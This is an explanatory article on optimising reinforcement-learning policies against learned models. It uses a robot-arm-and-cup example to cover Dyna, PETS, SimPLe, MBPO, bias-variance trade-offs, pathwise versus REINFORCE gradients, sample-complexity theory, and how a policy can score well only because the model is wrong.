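# Optimising against a learned model instead of the real environment: fewer real trials, and the risk of exploiting the model's errors

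## What does it mean to optimise against a learned model?

Optimising against a learned model means improving a way of acting by testing it on a predictive model, fitted to recorded data, instead of in the real environment. It is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and in engineering design, where the model is usually called a surrogate. People use it when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

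Trials in the model are easy to run, and averaging over thousands of them removes the chance variation that a handful of real trials would leave in a score. Averaging does not remove the model's own errors, because they are systematic. An optimiser that selects for the highest score can therefore end up with behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong.

### A robot arm and a cup

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to pick up a cup. At each moment, the *state* of the arm and its surroundings consists of the joint angles and speeds, the opening of the gripper, and the position of the cup. The controller picks an *action*, such as the motor voltages for the next tenth of a second, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. A designer might set the reward at 1 when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for jerky movement. The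 environment is everything the controller cannot change at will, so it includes the arm's own motors and linkages as well as the table and the cup.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects, usually with later rewards discounted. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.95, lifting the cup on the tenth step contributes 0.95⁹, about 0.63, and lifting it on the fortieth contributes only about 0.14, so a slow policy scores lower. The discount factor also determines roughly how many steps ahead count. This number, called the effective horizon, is 1/(1−γ), the discounted sum of a reward of 1 on every step forever. When γ is 0.95, it is 20.

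Researchers usually treat such a task as a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), defines one by its states and actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A single camera image that hides the cup's handle does not meet this condition, so a model has to use the history of images instead.

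A learned model estimates the transition function, and often the reward as well, from recorded steps. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and ordinary supervised learning trains the model to predict what came next, given the state and action. For a small problem, the model can be a table of counts. If the gripper closed on the handle ten times and the cup came up seven times, the estimated chance of success is 0.7. A real arm has far too many states for a table, so today the model is usually a neural network f, trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction f(s, a) and the next state in the data.

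Even the table of counts can be wrong. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5, but the arm was lucky in its real trials and the table puts it at 0.7. A million attempts inside the model will then give a success rate very close to 0.7.

J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π in an environment with dynamics p, and p̂ is the learned dynamics. Learning on the real arm means looking for the π that maximises J(π, p), while optimising against the model means maximising J(π, p̂). *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) describes this as replacing the true dynamics in the standard objective with an approximation. The policy's expected return on the real arm is still J(π, p).

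### The basic loop

Stanford's *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from 2025, builds the procedure up in stages. In full it goes like this:

1. Run some policy in the real environment, even a random one, and record what happens.
2. Fit a model to the records.
3. Improve the policy, or work out a plan, inside the model.
4. Run the result for real and add the new records to the old.
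5. Go back to fitting the model, or stop if the real performance is good enough or the budget of real trials has run out.

A small example in the slides shows why the new records have to go back into the model. An agent earns reward for height and starts on a slope that rises to the right and ends in a cliff. When it wanders randomly near the start, going right always takes it higher, so the best plan in a model fitted to that data is to keep going right, over the edge. The new policy reaches situations that differ from those in the training data, a mismatch that researchers call *distribution shift*. Once the records include the fall, the best plan in the refitted model is to climb to the top and stop. This correction requires one real failure, which may be tolerable if it breaks a cup but less so if it damages the arm.

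Sometimes a team can't collect more data. It may have last year's log of cup attempts but no access to the arm, or further trials may be too dangerous. Learning from a fixed dataset is called *offline* reinforcement learning, as opposed to *online* learning with fresh data. In the offline setting, the team can't use a trial run to find the cliff before the policy goes into use.

In other cases people can write the model down instead of fitting it. The rules of chess are a complete and exact model of chess, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, planned with the known rules and learned only how to evaluate positions and choose moves. Moerland and colleagues point out that a method with known dynamics can ignore model uncertainty, which a method with learned dynamics normally has to account for. A hand-written physics simulator of the arm falls in between. Its equations come from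 mechanics and are mostly right, but an engineer has to supply the friction of the gripper pads and the weight of the cup, and may get them wrong. The Stanford slides treat this as a separate case, in which most of the model is known and only the unknown parameters are fitted to data. They put almost all practical problems in the remaining group, where the dynamics are unknown and have to be learned.

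*Model-free* learning uses no model, so every update comes from real experience. The method either shifts the policy directly towards actions that paid off, or estimates the *value* of each state, meaning the expected return from there on, and picks actions accordingly. Moerland and colleagues distinguish learning with and without a model by the kind of access each has to the dynamics. A model gives reversible access, so a program can query any state and action, in any order, any number of times. The real arm gives irreversible access, because each action starts from the state the last one left behind. If the gripper knocks the cup over, somebody has to stand it up again before the arm can retry. Many model-free methods also store old transitions in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, and Moerland and colleagues consider the line between such a buffer and a model to be thin.

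Besides saving real trials, a model can learn from records that carry no reward, and a model of the arm fitted for cups may also work for spoons. But according to the Stanford slides, the model is fitted to predict accurately rather than to succeed at the task, it needs extra computation and tuning, and it is sometimes harder to learn than the policy. For example, it is easier to knock a cup off a table than to predict where the pieces will land.

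### Three uses of a model

The improvement step inside the model can take several forms, and they expose the result to the model's errors in different ways.

A program that plans at decision time consults the model before every action. In the simplest version, random shooting, it draws many random sequences of actions, runs each one through the model and picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward. The cross-entropy method refines this by keeping the best few sequences, fitting a probability distribution to them, drawing new sequences from that distribution and repeating. Usually the program carries out only the beginning of the chosen plan, observes the real state that results and plans again, which engineers call model-predictive control. Replanning corrects some of the model's mistakes as they occur, but it takes a lot of computation. According to the Stanford slides, the approach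 is practical mainly for short horizons, partly because models lose accuracy over long ones.

Their main case study, from 2019, resembles the cup example. A five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to move objects along set paths without dropping them. The model was a group of three small neural networks, and the planner used a modified cross-entropy method. The researchers alternated between collecting about 30 runs with the planner and updating the model. On a real hand, the system learned to rotate two Baoding balls in the palm in about four hours, with a second robot arm to put the balls back.

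**Generating training experience.** The model can also produce imagined rollouts, sequences of steps from which a learning method trains a policy as though they had really happened. The trained policy then acts without planning. The classic version of this idea is Dyna, described in Sutton (1990), *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna program applies the same learning rule to real and imagined experience. On each pass, it decides whether the step will be real or hypothetical, picks a state x (the current one, if the step is real) and chooses an action from its policy. It gets the reward r and the next state y from the world if the step is real, and from the model if it is hypothetical. A real step also updates the model. The program then moves its value estimate for x towards r + γ·value(y), and strengthens or weakens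 its tendency to take that action in x according to the error in the estimate.

Sutton tried this in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, using a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal. The program took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. With 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip, much sooner than with none. Halfway through the second trip, the version without hypothetical steps had learned only the last move before the goal. The version with 100 had worked out a policy over much of the maze, because hypothetical steps let it carry the value of the reward back from the goal through squares other than the one it was in.

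Sutton then changed the maze after the programs had learned it. When a barrier closed the short path, two of three Dyna variants found the other path after about 800 steps, and the third collected almost no further reward. When a shortcut opened instead, the only variant that found it was the one with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time. The other two variants' models did not include the shortcut, so planning with them gave no reason to look for it.

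Later methods keep Dyna's structure but replace the table with neural networks. The one Janner describes, model-based policy optimisation, starts short imagined rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment. It keeps them short because a model's errors accumulate when it runs on its own predictions, a problem called *compounding error*.

**Scoring finished candidates.** Here the model is used only to rank policies that other methods have produced. Suppose a team has 40 policies for the cup from different training runs. It can give each one a thousand attempts in the model and test the best three on the real arm. This is more cautious than training inside the model in one respect, because the policies were not shaped by the model's errors. But choosing the best of 40 scores is still optimisation, though weaker than training.

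Sources differ on how much of this counts as model-based reinforcement learning. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term for methods that use a model and store a policy or value function covering all states, which excludes pure planning over a learned model. Janner and the Stanford slides include such planning.

### Where the practice came from

Engineers were optimising against fitted models long before reinforcement learning researchers were. A single simulation of the airflow over a wing can take hours or days, so engineers can't simulate thousands of shapes. Instead, they simulate a limited number of well-chosen shapes and fit a surrogate to the results. The surrogate is a function that is quick to evaluate, traditionally a polynomial called a response surface. The engineers search it for a promising shape, run the full simulation on that shape, add the result to the data and repeat.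 This is the basic loop with wing shapes in place of policies. The "real" trial is often itself a simulation, so the surrogate may be approximating another model rather than an actual wing.

Control engineering contributed ways to use a learned model to choose actions over time. Control engineers call fitting a model to a machine's inputs and outputs "system identification". Adaptive control, which tunes controllers while they run, distinguished direct methods, which adjust the controller straight from experience, from indirect methods, which first estimate the system and then derive a controller from the estimate. By the 1960s, control engineers also had a name, "dual control", for the conflict between acting well on the current estimate and acting to improve it.

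Dyna brought these ideas into reinforcement learning without assuming that the model would be correct. The abstract of Sutton's 1991 article, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes planning with "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models".

The term *world model* has since spread well beyond mazes. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it from an early formulation by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that a neural network had learned to generate. The Dreamer systems then learned complex behaviour from rollouts in a compressed internal state. DeepMind's MuZero played at a superhuman level without access to the rules, using a model that predicts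 only the quantities needed for planning, without reconstructing the board or screen. More recent systems, which work at a much larger scale, include OpenAI's video generator Sora, DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments, and Nvidia's Cosmos, which is meant for robots and other physical machines.

Zidan and colleagues distinguish a narrow sense of "world model", a learned transition function with a reward predictor, from a broad sense that includes general-purpose simulators. They also note a dispute over whether a video generator such as Sora counts as one. In practice, a generator can be used to optimise the robot arm's policy only if it accepts actions as input. A video of an arm lifting a cup may be accurate in every detail, but a policy can't be optimised against it if the video stays the same when the motor commands change.

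## Why can a learned model reduce the number of real trials?

Suppose the robot arm makes one 50-step attempt at the cup and drops it. A method that scores policies by running them gets one number, a return of 0 for the current policy. A method that fits a model gets 50 records of how the arm and the cup responded to an action, and most of those steps may have gone well.

A learned model can reduce the number of real trials in four ways. Each recorded step can help estimate the score of every policy. The model can combine parts of different runs into sequences that never happened. Imagined rollouts use no real trials, so a program can run enough of them to average out chance variation. And if the model is differentiable, the program can calculate directly how to change the policy. These savings depend on assumptions about how the environment works, and where those are wrong, more data may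 not remove the error.

### Scoring many policies with the same data

The cup responds to a given movement of the gripper the same way whichever policy chose it, so a record of that response is relevant to any policy that might make the same movement. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a value function, which applies only to the policy that generated the data.

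Model-free methods can reuse old runs too, through importance weighting. If policy π₀ collected the runs and the question is how well policy π would do, each run's return gets the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / π₀(a₂|s₂)] × …

Each run's weight is the probability of its actions under π divided by their probability under π₀. The weighted average is correct on average, as long as π₀ has some chance of taking every action that π might take, and it requires no model because the environment's probabilities cancel. But each weight is a product of ratios, one for each action, so the spread of the weights grows exponentially with the length of the run.

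Suppose each step has two possible actions. The old policy picks each half the time, and the new one picks the first 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight by 1.04. After 50 steps the average squared weight is about 7, so by the usual rule of thumb 100 old runs are worth about 14 fresh ones. After 200 steps they are worth less than one fresh run. If the new policy always picks the first action, only runs in which the old policy also picked it every time count. With 20 steps, that is about one run in a million. A model can learn from every step at which the old policy took the first action, which is about half the data.

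### Recombining parts of different runs

In one attempt the arm reaches the handle neatly but grips too weakly. In another it knocks the cup sideways, recovers, grips firmly and then lets go too early. Neither attempt succeeds, but a model fitted to both can be used to find a sequence that does, by combining the approach from the first with the grip from the second.

Recombination also makes estimates more precise. Suppose a task has H independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9, and the arm attempts every step in each of 100 runs, even after a failure. The task succeeds only if every step does, so its true success rate is 0.9ᴴ. We can estimate this rate from the fraction of runs in which every step succeeded, or we can estimate each step's success rate from its 100 attempts and multiply the results. The second method uses a small learned model with one parameter per step.

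| | H = 20 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.122 | 0.0052 |
| Standard error from counting successful runs | 0.033 | 0.0072 |
| Standard error from multiplying step rates | 0.018 | 0.0012 |
| Runs that counting needs to match the multiplication | about 320 | about 3,400 |

The standard error from counting is √(p(1−p)/100), where p is the true success rate. In the multiplication, each step's estimated rate has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1/100 = 0.0009. Dividing this by the squared rate, 0.9², gives a relative variance of 0.00111 per step. The relative variance of the product over H steps is then 1.00111ᴴ − 1.

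At H = 50, counting is close to useless. Its standard error is larger than the success rate it estimates, and there is a 60% chance that none of the 100 runs succeeds. The multiplied estimate is typically off by about a quarter. It is more accurate because it combines steps from different runs. If each of 20 steps can come from any of the 100 runs, there are 100²⁰ possible combinations, and the product of the estimated rates is exactly the share of these in which every step succeeds. The combinations overlap heavily, so the product is only about as accurate as counting successes in 320 real runs.

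### Bias and variance

Multiplying the step rates is valid only because the steps are independent. Suppose instead that half the cups are wet and nobody records which. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with a dry cup and 85% with a wet one, so the average is still 0.9, but failures cluster in the runs with wet cups. At H = 20 the true success rate is the average of 0.95²⁰ and 0.85²⁰, about 0.199, while multiplying the average step rates gives 0.9²⁰, about 0.122.

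More data barely reduces the error of the multiplied estimate. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 lowers its typical error only from about 0.08 to about 0.077, while the standard error of counting falls from 0.040 to 0.004. At H = 50, the multiplied estimate is too low by a factor of more than seven.

Here the model underestimates the arm, but correlation can also make a model's estimate far too high. Suppose that in every run of a ten-step task, exactly one step fails, chosen at random. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, so multiplying the step rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.35, although the task never succeeds.

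Statisticians split the expected squared error of an estimate Ĵ of the true return J into two parts:

E[(Ĵ − J)²] = (E[Ĵ] − J)² + E[(Ĵ − E[Ĵ])²]

The first part is the squared *bias*, the error that remains on average however often one repeats the whole procedure. The second is the *variance*, the scatter from one repetition to the next. Counting has no bias and a variance of V₀/n for n runs. A model has a smaller variance, roughly V₁/n, and some bias B. It is therefore the more accurate of the two as long as

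n < (V₀ − V₁)/B²

For wet and dry cups at H = 20, V₀ is about 0.16, V₁ about 0.05 and B about 0.077, so the changeover comes at a little under 20 runs. With only ten runs, even this wrong model is the better choice. With a better model, the changeover comes after more runs. If the state includes whether the cup is wet, the steps are again independent given the state, and the bias disappears.

With a neural network there is usually no formula for the predicted return, so a program has to estimate it by averaging m imagined rollouts. This adds a third error, whose variance is proportional to 1/m and can be reduced with computation alone. In *PIPPS* (2018), Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues ran 600 policy evaluations of 300 simulated trajectories each between consecutive real trials, far more than anyone could run on a physical machine.

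It is possible to take some of the low bias of real data and some of a model's flexibility. Fröhlich, Lefarov and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, treat a buffer of old transitions as a crude model that returns the recorded next state whatever the action. For the policy that collected the data, its error vanishes as the data grow. It can't predict what a different action would do, which a learned model can, though a learned model's small errors build up over a rollout even for the old policy. Both kinds of error limit what a gain in the model is worth:

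real gain ≥ gain in the model − error on the new policy − error on the old policy

The method takes the recorded next state and adds the difference between the model's prediction for the new state and action and its prediction for the recorded ones. If the new policy repeats the recorded actions from the same starting state, the two predictions cancel and the rollout reproduces the real run exactly. This removes the error on the old policy, but the error on the new one still depends on the model.

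### Gradients through a model

So far the model has only scored policies. To improve a policy with thousands of parameters, a program also needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the return fastest.

REINFORCE, the classic model-free method, estimates the gradient from returns alone. The policy acts with some randomness, and each run contributes

ĝ = (G − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

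where b is a baseline, such as the average return. The actions in a run that beats the baseline become more likely and those in a poor run less likely. Statisticians call this a score-function or likelihood-ratio estimate. It is noisy because one number, the return, has to serve as a verdict on every action in the run. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give an upper bound on its variance that grows with the number of steps times the dimension of the problem, and falls with the number of runs.

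With a differentiable model, a program can use the chain rule to calculate how a small change in the policy affects the reward through each predicted state. In simple cases, this *pathwise* gradient is far more precise than REINFORCE's estimate. Suppose the reward is −u², where u is the distance of the grip force from its ideal value, and the policy aims at u = 1 with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The true gradient is −2. Single pathwise estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with about 2.9 for single REINFORCE estimates, even if the baseline is the reward without noise. REINFORCE therefore needs about 200 times as many trials for the same precision.

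Over long rollouts the comparison can reverse. The chain rule multiplies together one Jacobian per step, each measuring how much a small change in one state alters the next. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradients are Not All You Need* that this product can grow or shrink exponentially. If each step enlarges a small change by 10%, 100 steps enlarge it nearly 14,000 times, while shrinking it by 10% per step leaves almost nothing. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, they found that the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, although the loss was smooth when averaged over the policy's randomness.

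Parmas and colleagues had met the same problem with a learned model. Their task was to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and balance it. They shifted the policy's parameters along a straight line and estimated the gradient at each point. The pathwise gradient was well behaved at one end of the line, but its variance was about 400,000 times larger at the other, where they calculated that an accurate estimate would take some 400 million simulated trajectories. They call this "the curse of chaos". Likelihood-ratio estimates, which use predicted returns instead of following small changes through every step, were accurate in the same model with a few hundred trajectories. A noisy method that would need many trials on a real arm can be practical in a model, because the extra samples take only computation.

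Contact between objects causes a different problem. If a gripper either catches the handle or misses it, a tiny change of aim makes no difference to the outcome in almost every rollout. The pathwise gradient is therefore zero, even though better aim would raise the success rate. Because every sample is zero, the estimate has no variance, but it is biased. Suh and colleagues show that replacing the jump between missing and catching with a steep but continuous slope does not solve this in practice. If the gradient is 1,000 in one rollout out of 1,000 and zero in the rest, the true average is 1, but 100 samples will all be zero about 90% of the time. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it never differentiates the outcome.

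In their experiments, pathwise gradients did better than REINFORCE at pushing a block through a soft contact and worse when the contact was 100 times stiffer. The policy they trained with pathwise gradients to bounce balls towards a target with a paddle still missed many of the balls. They proposed mixing the two gradient estimates and relying more on REINFORCE where the two disagree.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these tests. They confirmed the failures at sharp discontinuities, but found that the mixing rule needed a tolerance that ranged from 0.005 to 100 million depending on the task. They then turned to three standard simulated control tasks and mixed the two estimates separately at each time step, giving more weight to whichever had less variance:

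weight on the pathwise gradient = V(REINFORCE) / [V(REINFORCE) + V(pathwise)]

This gave the best results on the two walking and hopping robots, even with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer, and it needed no test for discontinuities. Variance therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than bias on these tasks. But "bias" here means error relative to the simulator's own gradient, so if the simulator is wrong, an unbiased estimate can still push the real arm's policy in the wrong direction.

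### What the theory guarantees

The cleanest theoretical results are for environments with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, where the learner can sample the next state from any state and action. Theorists call this sampler a *generative model*, although it represents the true environment, not a learned one. A model-based method takes the same number of samples for each state and action, records the counts of next states in a table, and finds the best policy for the model defined by these counts.

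The best possible method needs, in the worst case, about

|S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total to find a policy within ε of the best return, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one ignores constants and logarithms. This is the *minimax* rate, and it grows with the cube of the effective horizon. Azar and colleagues proved in 2013 that planning in the table achieves it, but for policies their proof required roughly as many samples as the table has entries, |S|²|A|. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, removed that requirement. Their result covers any planning algorithm that solves the table accurately enough.

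In an environment with a million states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, the return is at most 10. By the formula, getting within 1 of the best return takes about 1,000 samples per state and action. A planner needs only the average value of the next state, which 1,000 samples can estimate well, even though they are far too few to estimate the probability of each of a million next states. So a model can describe the environment poorly and still be good enough for planning. The proof is difficult because the planner chooses its policy using the same random data that determine the policy's score, which makes the score a biased estimate. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended the guarantee, for slightly modified planners, down to the smallest sample sizes at which any method can do better than guessing.

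None of this gives models an advantage over the best model-free methods in this setting. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the first method to achieve the minimax rate without needing so many samples was model-free, a form of value iteration that explicitly controls the variance of its estimates. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state directly, can also reach the rate up to a logarithmic factor with similar corrections, according to *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019). *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) gives another model-free algorithm with the optimal rate. Every state has a separate table entry in this setting, so there is no structure for a model to exploit. The setting also leaves out much of the real difficulty, since nobody can place a robot arm in any state at will.

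A gap does appear when the dynamics have a simple form. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, with a quadratic cost. The state has n dimensions and the action has d. For a simple family of these systems, they compared fitting the linear model by least squares with running REINFORCE, using N trials of T steps each:

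| Method | How the excess cost scales |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N |
| REINFORCE, advantage baseline | at least nd²/N |
| REINFORCE, value-function baseline | at least Tn²d/N |
| REINFORCE, simple baseline | at least T²n³d/N |

The advantage baseline subtracts more of the predictable variation in the return than the other baselines do, and the simple baseline subtracts very little. With n = 10, d = 5 and T = 50, and ignoring constants, REINFORCE needs 5 times as many trials as the model with the advantage baseline, 500 times as many with the value baseline, and 250,000 times as many with the simple one. Tu and Recht gave REINFORCE the exact value and advantage functions, which it would normally have to estimate. They also proved that no method in a broad class can improve on the model's nd/N by more than a constant factor. The model can learn from the n numbers that each transition supplies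 about the dynamics, while REINFORCE has to find the policy from noisy costs. But the comparison favours the model, because the true system is linear and so the fitted model has no bias. The results also hold only as the number of trials becomes large.

*Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves a much larger gap between model-based and model-free methods. In a family of environments constructed for the proof, a model-based method finds a near-optimal policy in a number of runs polynomial in the horizon H. Any model-free method that uses far fewer than 2ᴴ runs has, on some environment in the family, at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy whose return is 0.5 below the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

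Their examples are *factored* environments, where the state consists of many variables and each depends on only a few others. Suppose there are 20 variables with four possible values each, and each depends on one variable from the step before. A table for one variable and one action then has 16 entries. If the variable could depend on all 20, the table would have over four trillion. The optimal value function need not split into parts that each depend on only a few variables, so it can be complicated even when the dynamics are simple.

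The theorem defines a model-free method as one that has access to states only through the outputs of a given set of functions, such as candidate value functions. If the set is rich enough, those outputs can reveal the state, and the lower bound then doesn't apply. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the models the learner considers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a much stronger assumption than having the correct value function among the candidates. The assumption would be false if the cups were wet and the model had no variable for wetness.

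### When a model should help

A model should save the most real trials when the dynamics are simpler than the value function. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, but nobody can write down the value of every position. The dynamics can also be the more complex of the two, as with the cup knocked off the table, where a model needs a lot of data to learn details that don't affect the choice of action.

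A learned model also saves more real trials when there are many policies to compare. Testing 40 policies with 100 attempts each takes 4,000 real attempts, while a model can score all 40 from one set of data. If the policies behave similarly, their scores will share many of the model's errors, which partly cancel in the comparison. The errors can differ when the policies reach different states, and the policy with the highest score may then be the one whose performance is most overestimated.

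More trials reduce variance but not the model's bias, so with enough trials, direct testing becomes better than using a biased model. Someone who can run a million quick, safe trials will probably pass that point. If each trial takes an hour or risks damaging the arm, they may have to stop well before it.

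## How large are the savings, and when do they disappear?

In the most favourable published comparisons, a learned model has cut the number of real steps by a factor of ten or more. But the savings depend heavily on the competing method, and also on the tasks. Some of the largest savings shrank when other researchers retuned the model-free method for small amounts of data, and others disappeared on a different set of tasks. Most of the comparisons use video games or simulated robots, so a "real" step is a step in the original game or simulator, which the learned model approximates.

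### Early savings in control tasks

In an early result on a maze task, Dyna needed 88% fewer real steps than Q-learning to reach an optimal policy, but about six times as much computation. Q-learning took 531,000 steps, with one value update per step, while Dyna took 62,000 steps and about 3.1 million updates (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996, *Reinforcement Learning*).

PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, learned to swing up and balance a hinged pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of interaction. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with error bars that widen away from the data, and it takes those error bars into account when it calculates a policy's expected return. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) write in *When to Trust Your Model* that Gaussian processes perform excellently when data are scarce. But the computation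 they require grows steeply with the amount of data, and later work mostly used neural networks.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, one of the best-known neural-network methods. PETS trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a probability distribution over next states, and plans with them before every action. It matched the final performance of model-free methods on several tasks. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

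SAC and PPO are both model-free, but SAC reuses old steps from a buffer, while PPO discards its data after each round of updates. By these figures, SAC needs about 16 times fewer samples than PPO, which is a larger saving than the model-based method achieves over SAC. Most of the 125-fold headline saving therefore comes from comparing against PPO, which would be a poor choice if real steps were scarce.

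### The dispute over Atari

The choice of baseline became an open dispute in 2019. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, a method that learns to play a game almost entirely inside a video prediction model. A network predicts the next screen and the reward from the last four screens and the player's action. PPO then trains a policy on 50-step imagined rollouts that start from recorded screens, with a value estimate added at the end to account for later rewards. The new policy plays 6,400 steps of the real game, the network trains on the new recordings, and the cycle runs 15 times. With some random play at the start, this totals 102,400 real steps, or just under two hours of play.

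Kaiser and colleagues mainly compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a strong model-free method that learns from stored transitions. On more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many real steps to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as many. However, they had tuned Rainbow to do well at a million steps, about ten times as many as SimPLe used.

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, retuned Rainbow for the smaller budget. Their version replayed a batch of 32 stored transitions after every real step, instead of every fourth step as in the original. It started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and used 20 steps of actual rewards before relying on a value estimate, up from 3. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 real steps and was about 25% ahead by 100,000, with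 higher scores on 17 of the 26 games.

In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues replied that this comparison used SimPLe's first published results, which they had since improved. With the newer results, each method outscored the other in 13 games. At 100,000 steps, the model's advantage over a well-tuned alternative was therefore roughly zero.

Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that we should have expected this. If a model perfectly reproduces the stored transitions, and a program queries it only at the stored states and actions, the model returns exactly what the replay buffer would. An imperfect model queried the same way should do no better than the buffer.

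They also show that a model can make learning unstable. Suppose there are two states, and a program estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. From either state, the next one is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the discounted value of the next state averages 0.99 × 1.5w, or 1.485w. An update in state 1 moves the estimate w toward 1.485w, which pushes w away from zero. An update in state 2 moves the estimate 2w toward 1.485w, which pushes w back toward zero about twice as hard. If more than about 68% of the updates happen in state 1, w grows without limit.

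The model in this example may be entirely correct. The instability comes from a mismatch between the states in the buffer and the states the model's dynamics would produce, half of which would be state 1. Uniform replay of whole stored runs avoids this mismatch because the states and transitions come from the same data. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that such replay is stable for linear value estimates like this one. They don't claim that instability is common in practice, and SimPLe was evidently stable enough to learn.

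They expect models to be more useful for choosing actions, because when a plan fails in reality, the failure provides real data that corrects the model, as the fall from the cliff does. They also suggest running models backwards, to predict which state and action could have led to a given state. A wrong forward prediction changes the value of a real state, while a wrong backward prediction changes the value of an imagined one, which may matter little. In a small maze with four rooms, backward planning learned faster than forward planning, though plain replay eventually did slightly better than the backward model when moves were deterministic.

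### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), from Janner and colleagues, appeared in the same month as this critique. It uses SAC to train the policy, so SAC alone is a natural comparison. The procedure is:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to all the real steps recorded so far. Each predicts a distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store it.
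3. Draw 400 stored states at random, and from each one run the current policy for k steps in the model. Pick one of the networks at random for each prediction.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined steps.
5. Go back to step 2, and refit the networks at regular intervals.

The rollout length k stays at 1 step on some tasks and rises during training to 15 or 25 on others. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so each imagined rollout covers only a small part of it. Because rollouts start from stored states, the program can practise the late parts of a run without imagining everything that came before.

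Janner and colleagues derive a lower bound on the policy's real return:

real return ≥ return with branched rollouts − 2r_max × [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1−γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m/(1−γ)]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, ε_π measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's prediction error in states that the new policy reaches. The first two terms in the bracket add up to γᵏε_π/(1−γ)². They account for starting rollouts from states that the old policy chose, and they shrink as the rollout length k increases. The last term accounts for the model's errors and grows with k.

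Lengthening the rollouts from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bound's policy-shift term by γᵏε_π/(1−γ) and raises its model-error term by ε_m/(1−γ). The extra step therefore improves the bound only if ε_m is less than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε_m is above 0.1 for the same ε_π, the best length is 0, which means not using the model.

In practice, a team can measure the model's error only on data from the old policy, so the first version of the bound adds a worst-case allowance of 2ε_π to that error. Each extra rollout step then adds at least 2ε_π/(1−γ) to the bound's error term and removes at most ε_π/(1−γ), so the best length is always 0. Janner and colleagues measured how fast the error grew as a policy moved away from the model's training data, and found that it grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data. With the measured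 rate in place of the worst case, the best length can be a few steps.

The bound helps explain the choice of rollout length, but it guarantees very little. In the 11-step example, it subtracts nearly 2,000 r_max from a return that cannot exceed 100 r_max.

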